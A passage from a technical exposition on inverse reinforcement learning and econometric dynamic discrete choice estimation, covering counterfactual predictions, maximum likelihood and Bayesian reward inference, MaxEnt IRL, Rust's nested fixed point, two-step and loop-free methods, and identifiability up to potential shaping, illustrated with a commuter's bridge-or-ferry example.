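Denmark's tax on new cars is a practical example of the problem. The tax has long been among the highest in the world, and Rawat and Rust explain that it has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a large cut from past data. If the rate had varied more, an analyst could have estimated the response with a reduced-form model, without inferring anyone's preferences. Similarly, if the junction log covered mornings both before and after a swap, an observer could count the trips under each arrangement.

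Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, therefore built a structural model of how people buy, keep and trade cars. They estimated it from nearly 39 million observations of changes in car ownership, then simulated the market under different taxes. A household's choice depends on the prices of both new and used cars, and a tax change affects both, so the simulations had to find a new equilibrium for the whole market at each tax rate.

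One study found that Denmark could collect more total tax revenue by lowering the tax on new cars. If it also raised the tax on fuel, people would own more and newer cars but drive less and emit less carbon dioxide, and tax revenue and overall welfare would rise. Researchers could not have predicted these effects from a table of past behaviour under the high tax.

The figures are still predictions about a market nobody has observed. Gillingham and colleagues report that the model fits the data well but, as the log-probability reward shows, a good fit under the old tax is weak evidence about behaviour under a new one. Confidence in the results has to come mainly from the model's assumptions about what car owners value and how the market sets prices.

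### When copying is enough

If nothing is going to change, the case for copying is strong. To infer the reward and forecast from it, the observer has to assume a softmax, choose β and γ, estimate a reward and compute the policy. Each step can introduce an error, and none improves on the copy's forecast of 73%. Copying can also forecast better after a change. If the agent takes the bridge out of habit, regardless of where it leads, the copy's forecast of 73.1% will be right after the swap and the 26.9% computed from the true reward will be wrong.

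Copying can also be useful for more than predicting behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, for a soft-optimal agent, the log-probability reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore use this reward to find a better policy than the agent's own without knowing the true reward.

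In the café example, suppose again that X has one café and Y has three, so the soft-optimal agent takes the ferry on 52.5% of mornings. Someone who imitated its most common action would take the ferry every time and earn 1 instead of 2. The log-probability reward avoids this mistake. The bridge gets −0.744 and the only café in X gets log 1 = 0, totalling −0.744. The ferry gets −0.645 and each café in Y gets log ⅓ = −1.099, totalling −1.744. The bridge route scores higher by exactly 1, the true difference in reward between the towns.

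### Predictions that need only part of the reward

Many questions concern a world that has changed only in part. Economists call a prediction about altered conditions a counterfactual. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out which counterfactuals can be predicted from the data even when many rewards fit. This is possible when every reward that fits the data predicts the same response. The observer can then use any of these rewards, including the log-probability one.

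Changes that add a known amount to a payoff pass the test. Suppose a toll takes 1 unit of reward from every bridge trip. The true payoffs become 1 and 1, and the log-probability rewards become −1.313 and −1.313, so both sets predict an even split. The observer must know the amount in units of reward before estimating anything, so a toll of 10 kroner doesn't qualify until the observer knows how much reward the agent loses with each krone.

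The log-probability reward also gives the right prediction when an option is removed. When X has two cafés and Y has one, the soft-optimal agent takes the bridge 84.5% of the time. If one of X's cafés closes, that share falls to 73.1% under the true reward. The log-probability reward gives −0.169 for the bridge and −0.693 for the remaining café, a total of −0.862, against −1.862 for the ferry and its café. The gap is 1, as it is under the true reward, so the prediction is also 73.1%. A plain copy of the agent's choices at the junction would still predict 84.5%, so it helps to run even a made-up reward through a model of how the agent plans.

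The log-probability reward generally gives wrong predictions when the transition probabilities change, as it did with the swap, and usually does when payoffs change by a percentage. If Y's payoff rises by half, from 1 to 1.5, the bridge's share should fall from 73.1% to 62.2%. But increasing the ferry's log-probability reward by half takes it from −1.313 to −1.970, which makes the ferry look worse and raises the bridge's predicted share to 84.0%. The prediction goes the wrong way because the effect of a percentage change depends on where zero is, and the zero point can't be inferred from the log.

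Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. To estimate such a model, analysts usually set one unknown cost or payoff to zero. Setting the firms' fixed costs to zero overstates profits, so the estimated entry cost has to be inflated to explain why more firms don't enter. The resulting model matches past behaviour perfectly but exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost. Setting the value of a closed firm's assets to zero has the opposite effect and can make the estimated entry cost negative. Cutting a negative cost by a percentage makes entry more expensive, so the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

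Rust ran a counterfactual of this type in his study of bus engines, varying the cost of replacing an engine to see how demand for replacements would respond. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost changes by a percentage, as it might when wages rise, the data alone don't determine the answer. Rust could give an answer because he assumed that replacement costs the same at any mileage and that the running cost of a new engine is zero.

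The difference also matters with real data. Scott modelled how American field owners decide whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later added resale prices as a measure of what land is worth to its owner. Under some assumptions about how the land market works, the new data led them to reject those zeros. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

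Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour, because a reward that predicts behaviour correctly can still be wrong about whether a change makes the agent better off. Suppose the payoffs in both towns double, to 4 and 2. The gap doubles under either reward, so both give the correct bridge share of 88.1%. With the true reward, the agent's average total, including hidden payoffs, rises by 1.81. With the log-probability reward, it falls by 0.50, because the log-probabilities are negative and doubling makes them lower.

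Further assumptions about the form of the reward can settle some of these questions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changed transitions are determined once one accepts the analysts' payoff formulas, though the accuracy of the predictions depends on those formulas. A weaker assumption may still narrow the range of answers. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes work that uses equalities and inequalities between payoffs to bound counterfactual outcomes. For instance, an observer who knows only that Y's payoff is between 0 and 2 can infer that raising it by half will leave the bridge's share between 50% and 73.1%. The correct figure of 62.2% lies inside that range, and the log-probability reward's 84.0% lies well outside it.

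## Estimating the reward from noisy choices

Once the observer has chosen a behavioural model, estimating the reward is a standard problem in statistics. For any candidate reward, the model gives a probability for each choice in the log. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that reward would have made exactly the observed choices:

L(R) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

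Here π is the policy the model predicts for the reward R. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the reward with the highest L. The choice probabilities can be multiplied because a softmax policy depends only on the current state, so given that state, earlier choices add no information about the next one. Rawat and Rust call L a partial likelihood because it covers only the choices. A full likelihood also includes the probabilities of the observed transitions, but analysts often estimate those separately beforehand.

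At the junction, let β = 1 and let d be the payoff gap, the bridge's payoff minus the ferry's. The model predicts a bridge share of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose the observer now has a longer log of 1,000 mornings, with 731 bridge trips and 269 ferry trips. The logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(d) = 731 log p + 269 log(1 − p)

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to d is 731 − 1,000p. The slope is zero at the maximum, where p = 0.731 and d = log(731/269) = 1.00. The best estimate is therefore the gap at which the predicted number of bridge trips equals the actual number.

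The estimate is more precise when the curve bends more sharply at its peak. The curvature there is 1,000 × p(1 − p) = 196.6, so the standard error is 1/√196.6 = 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 1.14. The original log of 100 mornings gives almost the same estimate, 0.99, but with a standard error of 0.23 and an interval from 0.55 to 1.44. Compared with a gap of 1, a gap of 0.8 makes the short log 1.5 times less likely and the long log 57 times less likely.

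Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of mornings, so halving it takes four times as many mornings. The error also depends on how noisy the agent is. If the true gap were 5, the agent would take the ferry on about 7 mornings in 1,000, and the standard error would be 0.39, more than five times as large. About half of all 100-morning logs from such an agent would contain no ferry trips. For those logs, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so there is no finite estimate.

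The standard error of 0.07 covers only chance variation in which mornings the observer saw. It depends on the assumptions that the agent follows a softmax, that β is 1 (the log of choices determines only β times the reward gap), and that the mornings are independent. If a visiting friend keeps the agent on the ferry for a week, those seven trips are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

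### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A log with no ferry trips is less of a problem for an observer who starts with some idea of which payoffs are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proposed treating the reward as an unknown with a prior probability distribution. Each observed choice updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | log) ∝ L(R) × P(R)

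P(R) is the prior, and the result is the posterior. The answer is a whole distribution over rewards instead of a single best one.

Suppose the observer knows that either X's reward is 1 higher than Y's or Y's is 1 higher than X's, and considers the two equally likely at the start. With β = 1, a bridge trip has probability 0.731 if X's reward is higher and 0.269 if Y's is. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each bridge trip multiplies the odds in favour of X by e and each ferry trip divides them by e. After seven bridge trips and three ferry trips, the odds are e⁷⁻³ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the probability that X's reward is higher is 98.2%.

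Without the three ferry trips, the odds would have been e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. The trips cut them by a factor of 20, but the odds still strongly favour X. If we had assumed that the agent always chose optimally, a single trip each way would have ruled out both hypotheses. An observer who initially thought it ten times more likely that Y pays more would end up with odds of only 5.5 to 1 for X.

Real problems have far more than two candidate rewards, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for them. An observer with no information can treat every reward within some range as equally likely. If most states probably have a reward near zero, a bell curve or a more sharply peaked Laplace distribution centred on zero works better. In a planning problem, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, the prior can favour both ends of the range. For an adventure game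 in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because whether some distant door is locked rarely matters once the agent has reached the treasure.

If the observer needs a single estimate, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error. In the example with two hypotheses, the mean is a gap of 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. The most probable reward is another common choice, but Ramachandran and Amir advise against it because the posterior in IRL usually has several separate peaks, and the tallest may be unrepresentative. They also prove that, for an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf in the same environment, the best policy is the optimal one for the mean reward. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its value under the mean reward equals its average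 value over the posterior.

The posterior mean can rarely be computed exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward. It accepts the change if the posterior is higher at the new reward, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards approaches the posterior mean. Finding the optimal Q-values for every proposed reward takes the most computation. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by keeping track of the optimal policy, which usually changes little, if at all, after a small change in reward.

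Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior over N states, the number of steps the walk needs grows only as N², but their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they consider this requirement harmless, but it changes the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent unless β rises to compensate. If β grows in proportion to N, the bound becomes exponential.

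The proof also treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant. This makes no difference for the two hypotheses above, which have the same denominator. But if each payoff could be anything from −2 to 2, leaving out the denominator would make 2 and 2 the most probable pair, because raising either payoff would always raise the score. A practical sampler has to recompute the denominator for every reward.

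Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated imperfect agent. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. Neither agent followed a softmax, so this is some evidence that the method tolerates other kinds of error, although the comparison was with an algorithm that assumes no errors.

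Later work kept the Boltzmann likelihood but changed the sampler. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this likelihood as standard. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk in one kind of environment and a faster sampler, ValueWalk, in environments where every state had its own random reward. ValueWalk samples mainly Q-values and then converts them into rewards. This is easier than computing Q-values from rewards because it only requires subtracting the discounted future value, not solving the Bellman equation.

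The same study also tried variational inference, which searches for a simple distribution close to the posterior instead of sampling, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to request next. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that practitioners generally prefer a single maximum likelihood estimate because it scales better to large problems.

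### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The most widely used way to obtain such an estimate comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who approached the problem from another direction in 2008. Their method describes each action by a list of features, such as distance, toll and destination, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a)

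The observer knows the features and has to estimate the weights θ. An agent's feature counts are the discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories. A policy with the same expected feature counts as the agent earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

Many policies may match the counts. Suppose X has two cafés and the only feature is whether the agent reaches X. An agent that always goes to the same café matches the counts as well as one that alternates. Maximum entropy IRL selects the most random of the matching policies, which splits the visits evenly because the counts are the same whichever café the agent visits. Maximising entropy while matching the counts introduces one multiplier for each feature. As Rawat and Rust explain, these multipliers are the reward weights, and the selected policy is the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

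The same weights maximise the likelihood of the log under the soft-optimal model. With β = 1, the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is

observed feature count − feature count expected under the present weights

At the junction this was 731 − 1,000p. If the agent reaches X more often than the present weights predict, the weight on reaching X should go up. The full algorithm repeats this correction:

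1. Compute the average feature counts in the log, and set all the weights to a starting value such as zero.
2. Backward pass: solve the soft Bellman equation for the present weights, which gives the soft Q-values and the policy.
3. Forward pass: starting from the agent's initial states, work out how often this policy would take each action in each state, and add up the features it would collect.
4. Add to each weight a step size times the observed count minus the expected count.
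5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counts agree.

For the junction, suppose that Y's payoff is fixed at 1 and the single weight is the extra payoff in X. The observed count is 0.731 per morning. A weight of 0 predicts 0.5, which is 0.231 too low, so a step size of 4 raises the weight to 4 × 0.231 = 0.92. The new weight predicts 0.716, still slightly too low, and the next two rounds raise the weight to 0.98 and then 1.00.

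The backward pass affects the estimate when the choice leads to further options, for example when X has two equally good cafés and Y has one. If discounting is negligible, a bridge share of 73.1% then implies a payoff gap of only 1 − log 2 = 0.31. Ramachandran and Amir's method uses ordinary Q-values, so it would still estimate the gap at about 1.

The 2008 version measured entropy over whole trajectories. Rawat and Rust note that this works when the outcome of each action is certain, but that otherwise it counts the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, which biases the model towards risky actions. A 2010 version by Ziebart and two colleagues corrected this by using "causal" entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices.

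Both versions need the transition probabilities and a list of states short enough to go through one by one. Guided cost learning (2016) removed the second requirement. It replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, estimates the expected counts from sampled trajectories, and improves the policy only a little between changes to the reward. Adversarial methods do not need a model of the transitions. They train one network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a learner's, and train the learner to make the two indistinguishable.

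The output of the network that tells them apart depends on the environment it was trained in, so it isn't automatically usable as a reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy trained by an ordinary adversarial method failed completely. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) has a separate component to account for the effects of the environment, and the robot could learn a new crawling gait from the AIRL reward.

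### Rust's nested fixed point method

Economists had been maximising the same kind of likelihood since the 1980s. In Rust's nested fixed point method, an outer loop adjusts the reward's parameters to increase the likelihood. For each set of parameter values it tries, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to find how an agent with that reward would behave. The solution is a "fixed point" because putting it into the right-hand side of the equation returns it unchanged. For the bus engines, each set of values is a guess at the costs of replacing and running an engine, and the inner loop calculates how often Zurcher would replace engines at each mileage if the guess were right.

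When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the nested method is nearly the same calculation as maximum entropy IRL. It also allows other formulas for the reward, and it can estimate unknown parameters of the transition probabilities along with the reward.

The inner loop takes most of the time. The simplest way to solve the equation is to start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. When γ = 0.9, about 22 rounds are enough to make the error ten times smaller. With daily decisions and γ = 0.9997, it can take about 7,700. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but the work in each grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states means a thousand times as much work. The number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed, and six variables with ten values each make a million states.

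One proposed shortcut drops the inner loop, treating the values as additional unknowns and requiring the optimiser to satisfy the Bellman equation only at the end. Its inventors reported in 2012 that it was much faster than Rust's method. Rawat and Rust attribute that result to the slow inner solver used in the comparison. With Newton's method in the inner loop, the two methods take roughly the same time, and Rust's is faster on test problems with large samples.

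### Estimating the policy first

Hotz and Miller found in 1993 that an observer can often avoid solving the agent's decision problem, because the agent has already solved it. The observer first estimates the policy directly from the log, then uses that estimate to predict what the agent will do in later states, rather than computing the best action there.

An observer can even estimate the hidden payoffs from the log. In the hidden-shock model, the average shock for a chosen action is −(1/β) log π(a | s). At the junction with two equally good cafés in X and one in Y, suppose that the agent takes the bridge on 845 of 1,000 mornings and, when in X, visits each café about half the time. Suppose also that β = 1 and the observer knows that the cafés themselves add no payoff. The choice of café in X is then worth −log ½ = 0.69 on average, and the single café in Y adds nothing. The log-odds of the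 bridge, log(845/155) = 1.70, must equal the payoff gap plus 0.69, so the gap is 1.00.

In larger problems, the observer computes the features that the agent can expect to collect after each action if it keeps following the estimated policy. This requires solving one set of linear equations for each feature and one more for the hidden payoffs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, none of these equations involves the weights, so the observer solves them only once. The observer then finds the weights with an ordinary logit regression.

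The disadvantage is that errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward. Suppose the observer followed the agent to the cafés on only ten mornings and saw eight visits to one and two to the other. The estimated value of having a choice falls from 0.69 to 0.50, and the estimated payoff gap rises to 1.20. The nested fixed point method avoids this error because it computes the even split from the fact that the cafés are equally good.

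In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a remedy called nested pseudo-likelihood. The observer uses the estimated reward to compute a better estimate of the policy, then re-estimates the reward from that policy. In the example, the equally good cafés now get equal shares, and the gap returns to 1.00. If the repetitions converge, the result is the same as maximising the partial likelihood by Rust's method. Even one round removes most of the error in large samples, because the agent's policy already maximises its value (including the hidden payoffs), and a small change in policy barely changes the value near a maximum.

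The observer can also avoid estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that learns the expected features directly from recorded transitions, using temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique. It is less precise than Rust's method when the observer has the right formula for the transitions, but it avoids the errors a wrong formula causes.

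### Rewards with many parameters

Two-step estimation loses much of its speed when the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. If the reward is a neural network, each change to the network changes the value of following the estimated policy, so the observer has to solve the linear equations again. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that economists generally overlook this extra computation. Their unnested fixed point estimator removes it.

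The value of a fixed policy is the sum, over all states, of how often the agent will visit each state (with later visits discounted) times the reward there. The visits depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so Oğuz and Bray compute the visits first and then find the value for any candidate reward by multiplying and adding. Computing the visits from every state would take too much computation in a large problem, so they take random weighted combinations of the conditions that the Q-values must satisfy. They use slightly more combinations than the reward has parameters and look for the reward that comes closest to satisfying all the combinations.

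They tested the estimator on a simulated grocery store that decides each day how much stock to order. The unknown part of the reward was the cost of holding stock, an irregular function of three variables, which they modelled with neural networks of 85 to 93 parameters. The simulated log had about 1.07 million decisions. When the search started from a single point, the new estimator was 435 to 7,575 times faster than the nested fixed point method and 419 to 5,669 times faster than a standard two-step estimator.

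In a version with 5,400 states, computing the visits took about 15 minutes, and each search then took an average of 20 seconds. The nested method averaged five days per search, even though Oğuz and Bray stopped any run that reached seven days. They stopped 62% of the nested method's runs and 60% of the two-step estimator's at that limit.

The new estimator is faster but no more accurate. In the smaller version, with 540 states, its best result explained 97.3% of the variation in the true holding cost, compared with 98.2% for the nested method and 98.4% for the two-step one. Oğuz and Bray chose these best results by comparing them with the true cost, which an analyst with real data couldn't do.

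Most individual searches also produced poor results. For each estimator, at least 80% of the results had errors at least 50% larger than the smallest error achieved with the same network and optimiser. Oğuz and Bray calculate that an analyst needs at least 21 starting points for a 99% chance of getting an adequate result. Running that many searches is easy when each takes 20 seconds, but not when each takes five days.

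### Replacing the loop with standard learning tools

Two other recent methods also start from the estimated policy, but they use general-purpose machine learning for the remaining steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* builds on the fact that the log-probability reward fits a soft-optimal policy exactly. Its method, GenPQR, converts that made-up reward into the true one with the help of a reward that the observer already knows. In the simplest version, the observer knows what one "anchor" action pays in each state. With β = 1, the steps are:

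1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Subtract the anchor's known reward g(s) from each log-probability. Treating the result as a reward, estimate the Q-value U(s, a) of taking action a now and the anchor action at every later step. This takes a series of regressions on the recorded transitions.
3. Compute the reward as R(s, a) = U(s, a) − U(s, anchor) + g(s).

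Suppose the observer knows that the ferry's reward is 1. The log-probabilities are −0.313 for the bridge and −1.313 for the ferry, so U is −1.313 for the bridge and −2.313 for the ferry. The observer then estimates the bridge's reward as −1.313 + 2.313 + 1 = 2, which matches its true reward.

An earlier method, DeepPQR, is similar but learns the anchor action's value only from transitions in which the agent took that action, whereas GenPQR can use every transition. In simulations with few recorded anchor actions, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, and took about 30% less time. When data were plentiful, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

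GenPQR with its best combination of tools also had a lower error than maximum entropy IRL in these simulations, 0.37 against 1.17. That comparison is less informative because the experimenters used the maximum entropy model's learned Q-values, which include future rewards, as its estimate of the reward.

The anchor can also be the average reward in each state. For example, a hospital might have one set of records showing which treatments doctors chose and another showing how patients fared, without the treatments. If the doctors in both sets made decisions in the same way, the outcomes give this average and the choices show how the reward differs between treatments. In a simulation with 20 actions, 5,000 additional trajectories of outcomes cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

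GenPQR has trouble with agents that rarely err, because small errors in a tiny probability become large errors in its logarithm. Mistaking a ferry share of 0.1% for 0.2% changes the log-probability by 0.69. In the experiments, the software therefore kept all estimated probabilities between 1% and 99%. At a junction with two options, the largest payoff gap it could recover would then be log 99, or about 4.6.

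Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, developed a method for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. It starts with a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into an action like the expert's through a series of small corrections. The corrections point towards more probable actions. For a soft-optimal agent, the Q-value rises in the same direction, so the method can fit a Q-function by matching its slopes to the corrections.

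Slopes show how actions compare within a state but not how states compare with each other, so another network estimates an offset for each state. Its training favours offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give a value of zero to states where the task has ended. The last stage subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value to get the immediate reward. Each stage runs only once, and none requires finding the best policy for a trial reward.

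Training, including the time to train the diffusion policy, took between 0.43 and 1.87 hours across six simulated maze and robotics tasks. This was about two to three times faster than the fastest competing method on each task. The correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Correlation ignores the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them, so it is a weaker test than the squared errors reported for GenPQR. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues removed half or three-quarters of the demonstrations, because the slopes are reliable only near actions that the expert took. The preference for small rewards is a convention that makes the answer unique, and the true rewards may not follow it.

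### Choosing a method

Suppose the agent takes the bridge on 731 of 1,000 trips, β = 1, and there is nothing to choose after the crossing. All the methods suited to discrete choices then give a payoff gap of about 1.0, provided any prior is weak. In larger problems they differ in what the observer has to supply, how much computation they need and when they fail. In the table, "dynamics" means the transition probabilities, which the observer can often estimate from the log. The observer also needs the discount factor and β, which usually have to come from outside the log.

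| Method | What the observer supplies | Main computation | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | Dynamics and a prior over rewards | Updating the optimal policy for each sampled reward | Large state spaces; a misleading prior when data are scarce |
| Maximum entropy IRL (original form) | Dynamics and features | A backward and a forward pass for each change in the weights | Large state spaces; missing features |
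| Nested fixed point | Dynamics and a formula for the reward | Solving the soft Bellman equation for each trial reward | Large state spaces; γ close to 1 with a simple solver |
| Two-step estimation | Dynamics and features | One set of linear equations per feature, plus one | States or actions that rarely appear in the log |
| Unnested fixed point | Dynamics and a formula or network for the reward | Slightly more sets of equations than parameters, solved once | Poor policy estimates; too few starting points |
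| GenPQR | Recorded transitions and an anchor reward in each state | One classifier and a series of regressions | Nearly deterministic agents; a wrong anchor |
| Loop-free IRL | Dense demonstrations and other recorded trajectories | Training several networks once each | Sparse demonstrations |

Features and anchors both supply information that the log lacks, and more data will not correct them if they are wrong. If the observer believes that the ferry's reward is 0 when it is really 1, GenPQR will estimate the bridge's reward as 1 instead of 2. The estimated difference between the two is still correct at the junction, but in problems with several steps a wrong anchor can also distort the comparison between actions.

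If an agent almost never errs, it may be better to leave noise out of the model. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, assume perfect optimality, as Ng and Russell did. Finding a reward then becomes a convex problem, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a poor answer. Given the complete optimal policy for a grid of 256 squares, their program found a reward in 1.65 seconds, and the best policy for that reward matched the original on 94% of squares.

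When the agent's behaviour is very inconsistent, the same program either finds no solution or returns a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues divide the log into periods in which the agent pursued a single goal and estimate a separate reward for each. This works for an animal that looks for food and then for water, but it would not help with the commuter at the junction, whose ferry trips are scattered among the bridge trips.

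## How far noisy choices determine the reward

If the log is infinitely long and the behavioural model is correct, the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and β. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward cannot come from too little data or a wrong behavioural model.

Noise helps the observer, as it did with two crossings, and it helps more when there are more options. Suppose the junction also has a tunnel to a town Z, where the reward is −1. A perfect maximiser takes the bridge every morning, so an observer can't tell from its log whether it would switch to the ferry or the tunnel if the bridge closed. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes the bridge on 70.5% of mornings, the ferry on 25.9% and the tunnel on 3.5%. The logarithms of the ratios between these shares show that the bridge's reward is 1 higher than the ferry's, and the ferry's is 2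 higher than the tunnel's.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Raising all of a state's Q-values by the same amount therefore changes no choice there, so choices don't reveal the overall level of the Q-values. This ambiguity would be minor in single-step problems. With several steps, a higher level in one state also makes every action that leads to it more valuable, but changes to rewards elsewhere can cancel the effect.

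### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal agent. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem is that exactly one reward function produces this policy and has v as its soft value:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

The proof starts with a soft-optimal policy, which satisfies π(a | s) = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so Q(s, a) must equal (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s). Subtracting the discounted future value from Q gives the formula with V in place of v, so no other reward can have this policy and this value. Conversely, if the formula defines the reward and v is used as the future value, the Q-values are (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Their soft maximum is v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1, so v solves the soft Bellman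 equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's true value and π is its policy.

The theorem also covers the hidden-shock model, since Gumbel shocks lead to the same policy.

In the junction example, suppose each crossing and each town has its own payoff. The agent collects the town's payoff after it arrives, and a finished day has a value of 0. Suppose also that β = 1 and that γ is close enough to 1 that discounting makes no visible difference. The observer may then choose any values for the junction, for X and for Y. All four rewards below produce a bridge share of 73.1%.

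| v(junction) | v(X) | v(Y) | Bridge | Ferry | Town X | Town Y | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0 | The log-probability reward |
| 2.313 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Enjoys the crossings |
| 2.313 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Wants to be in the towns |
| 2.313 | −100 | 0 | 102 | 1 | −100 | 0 | Adores the bridge, dreads X |

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, the observer must infer 245 rewards from 196 independent probabilities. The junction example has four payoffs and one observed share, so three numbers are free.

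*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite problems to very general state and action spaces, over a fixed number of steps. It also makes explicit that the rewards of states and actions the agent never reaches can be anything.

### Potential shaping

Moving from one row of the table to another is an example of potential shaping. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and change the reward of each transition to

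R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The second and fourth rows differ by a potential of 100 at X. An agent that takes the bridge receives an extra 100 for entering X and loses 100 when it leaves. Over a complete trip, the added rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The total reward therefore changes by the same amount under every policy, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

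Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved the converse for soft-optimal agents. In a fixed environment, any two rewards R(s, a) that produce the same policy differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. The converse is false for a perfect maximiser. Cutting the ferry's payoff from 1 to −50 isn't potential shaping, yet a perfect maximiser would take the bridge every morning either way.

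### Comparing the behavioural models

Skalse and Abate give the exact ambiguity for all three common behavioural models. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second kind of freedom. In the foggy river example, the ferry reaches Y nine times in ten and otherwise turns back. A reward of 1 for reaching Y and 0 for turning back averages 0.9 per ferry trip. A reward of 0 for reaching Y and 9 for turning back also averages 0.9. The agent's choices depend only on the average, so the observer can't tell whether the traveller wants to reach Y or wants the ferry to turn back.

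Skalse and Abate prove that, for both Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, a redistribution of this kind, or both. The ambiguity has the same form under both models, but the rewards that fit the log can differ. When X has two equally good cafés and Y has one, no reward that fits the log under one model fits it under the other, because having a choice of cafés has a different value under each model.

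As with the log-probability reward, this ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit rank every possible policy in the same order. The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent leaves the reward much more ambiguous. Except in the smallest problems, with one state and two actions, rewards that share the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently, as with the ferry and the tunnel. Even the set of optimal policies is certain only if the agent sometimes takes every action that ties for best, since an agent that always takes the same one of two equally good routes doesn't reveal the tie.

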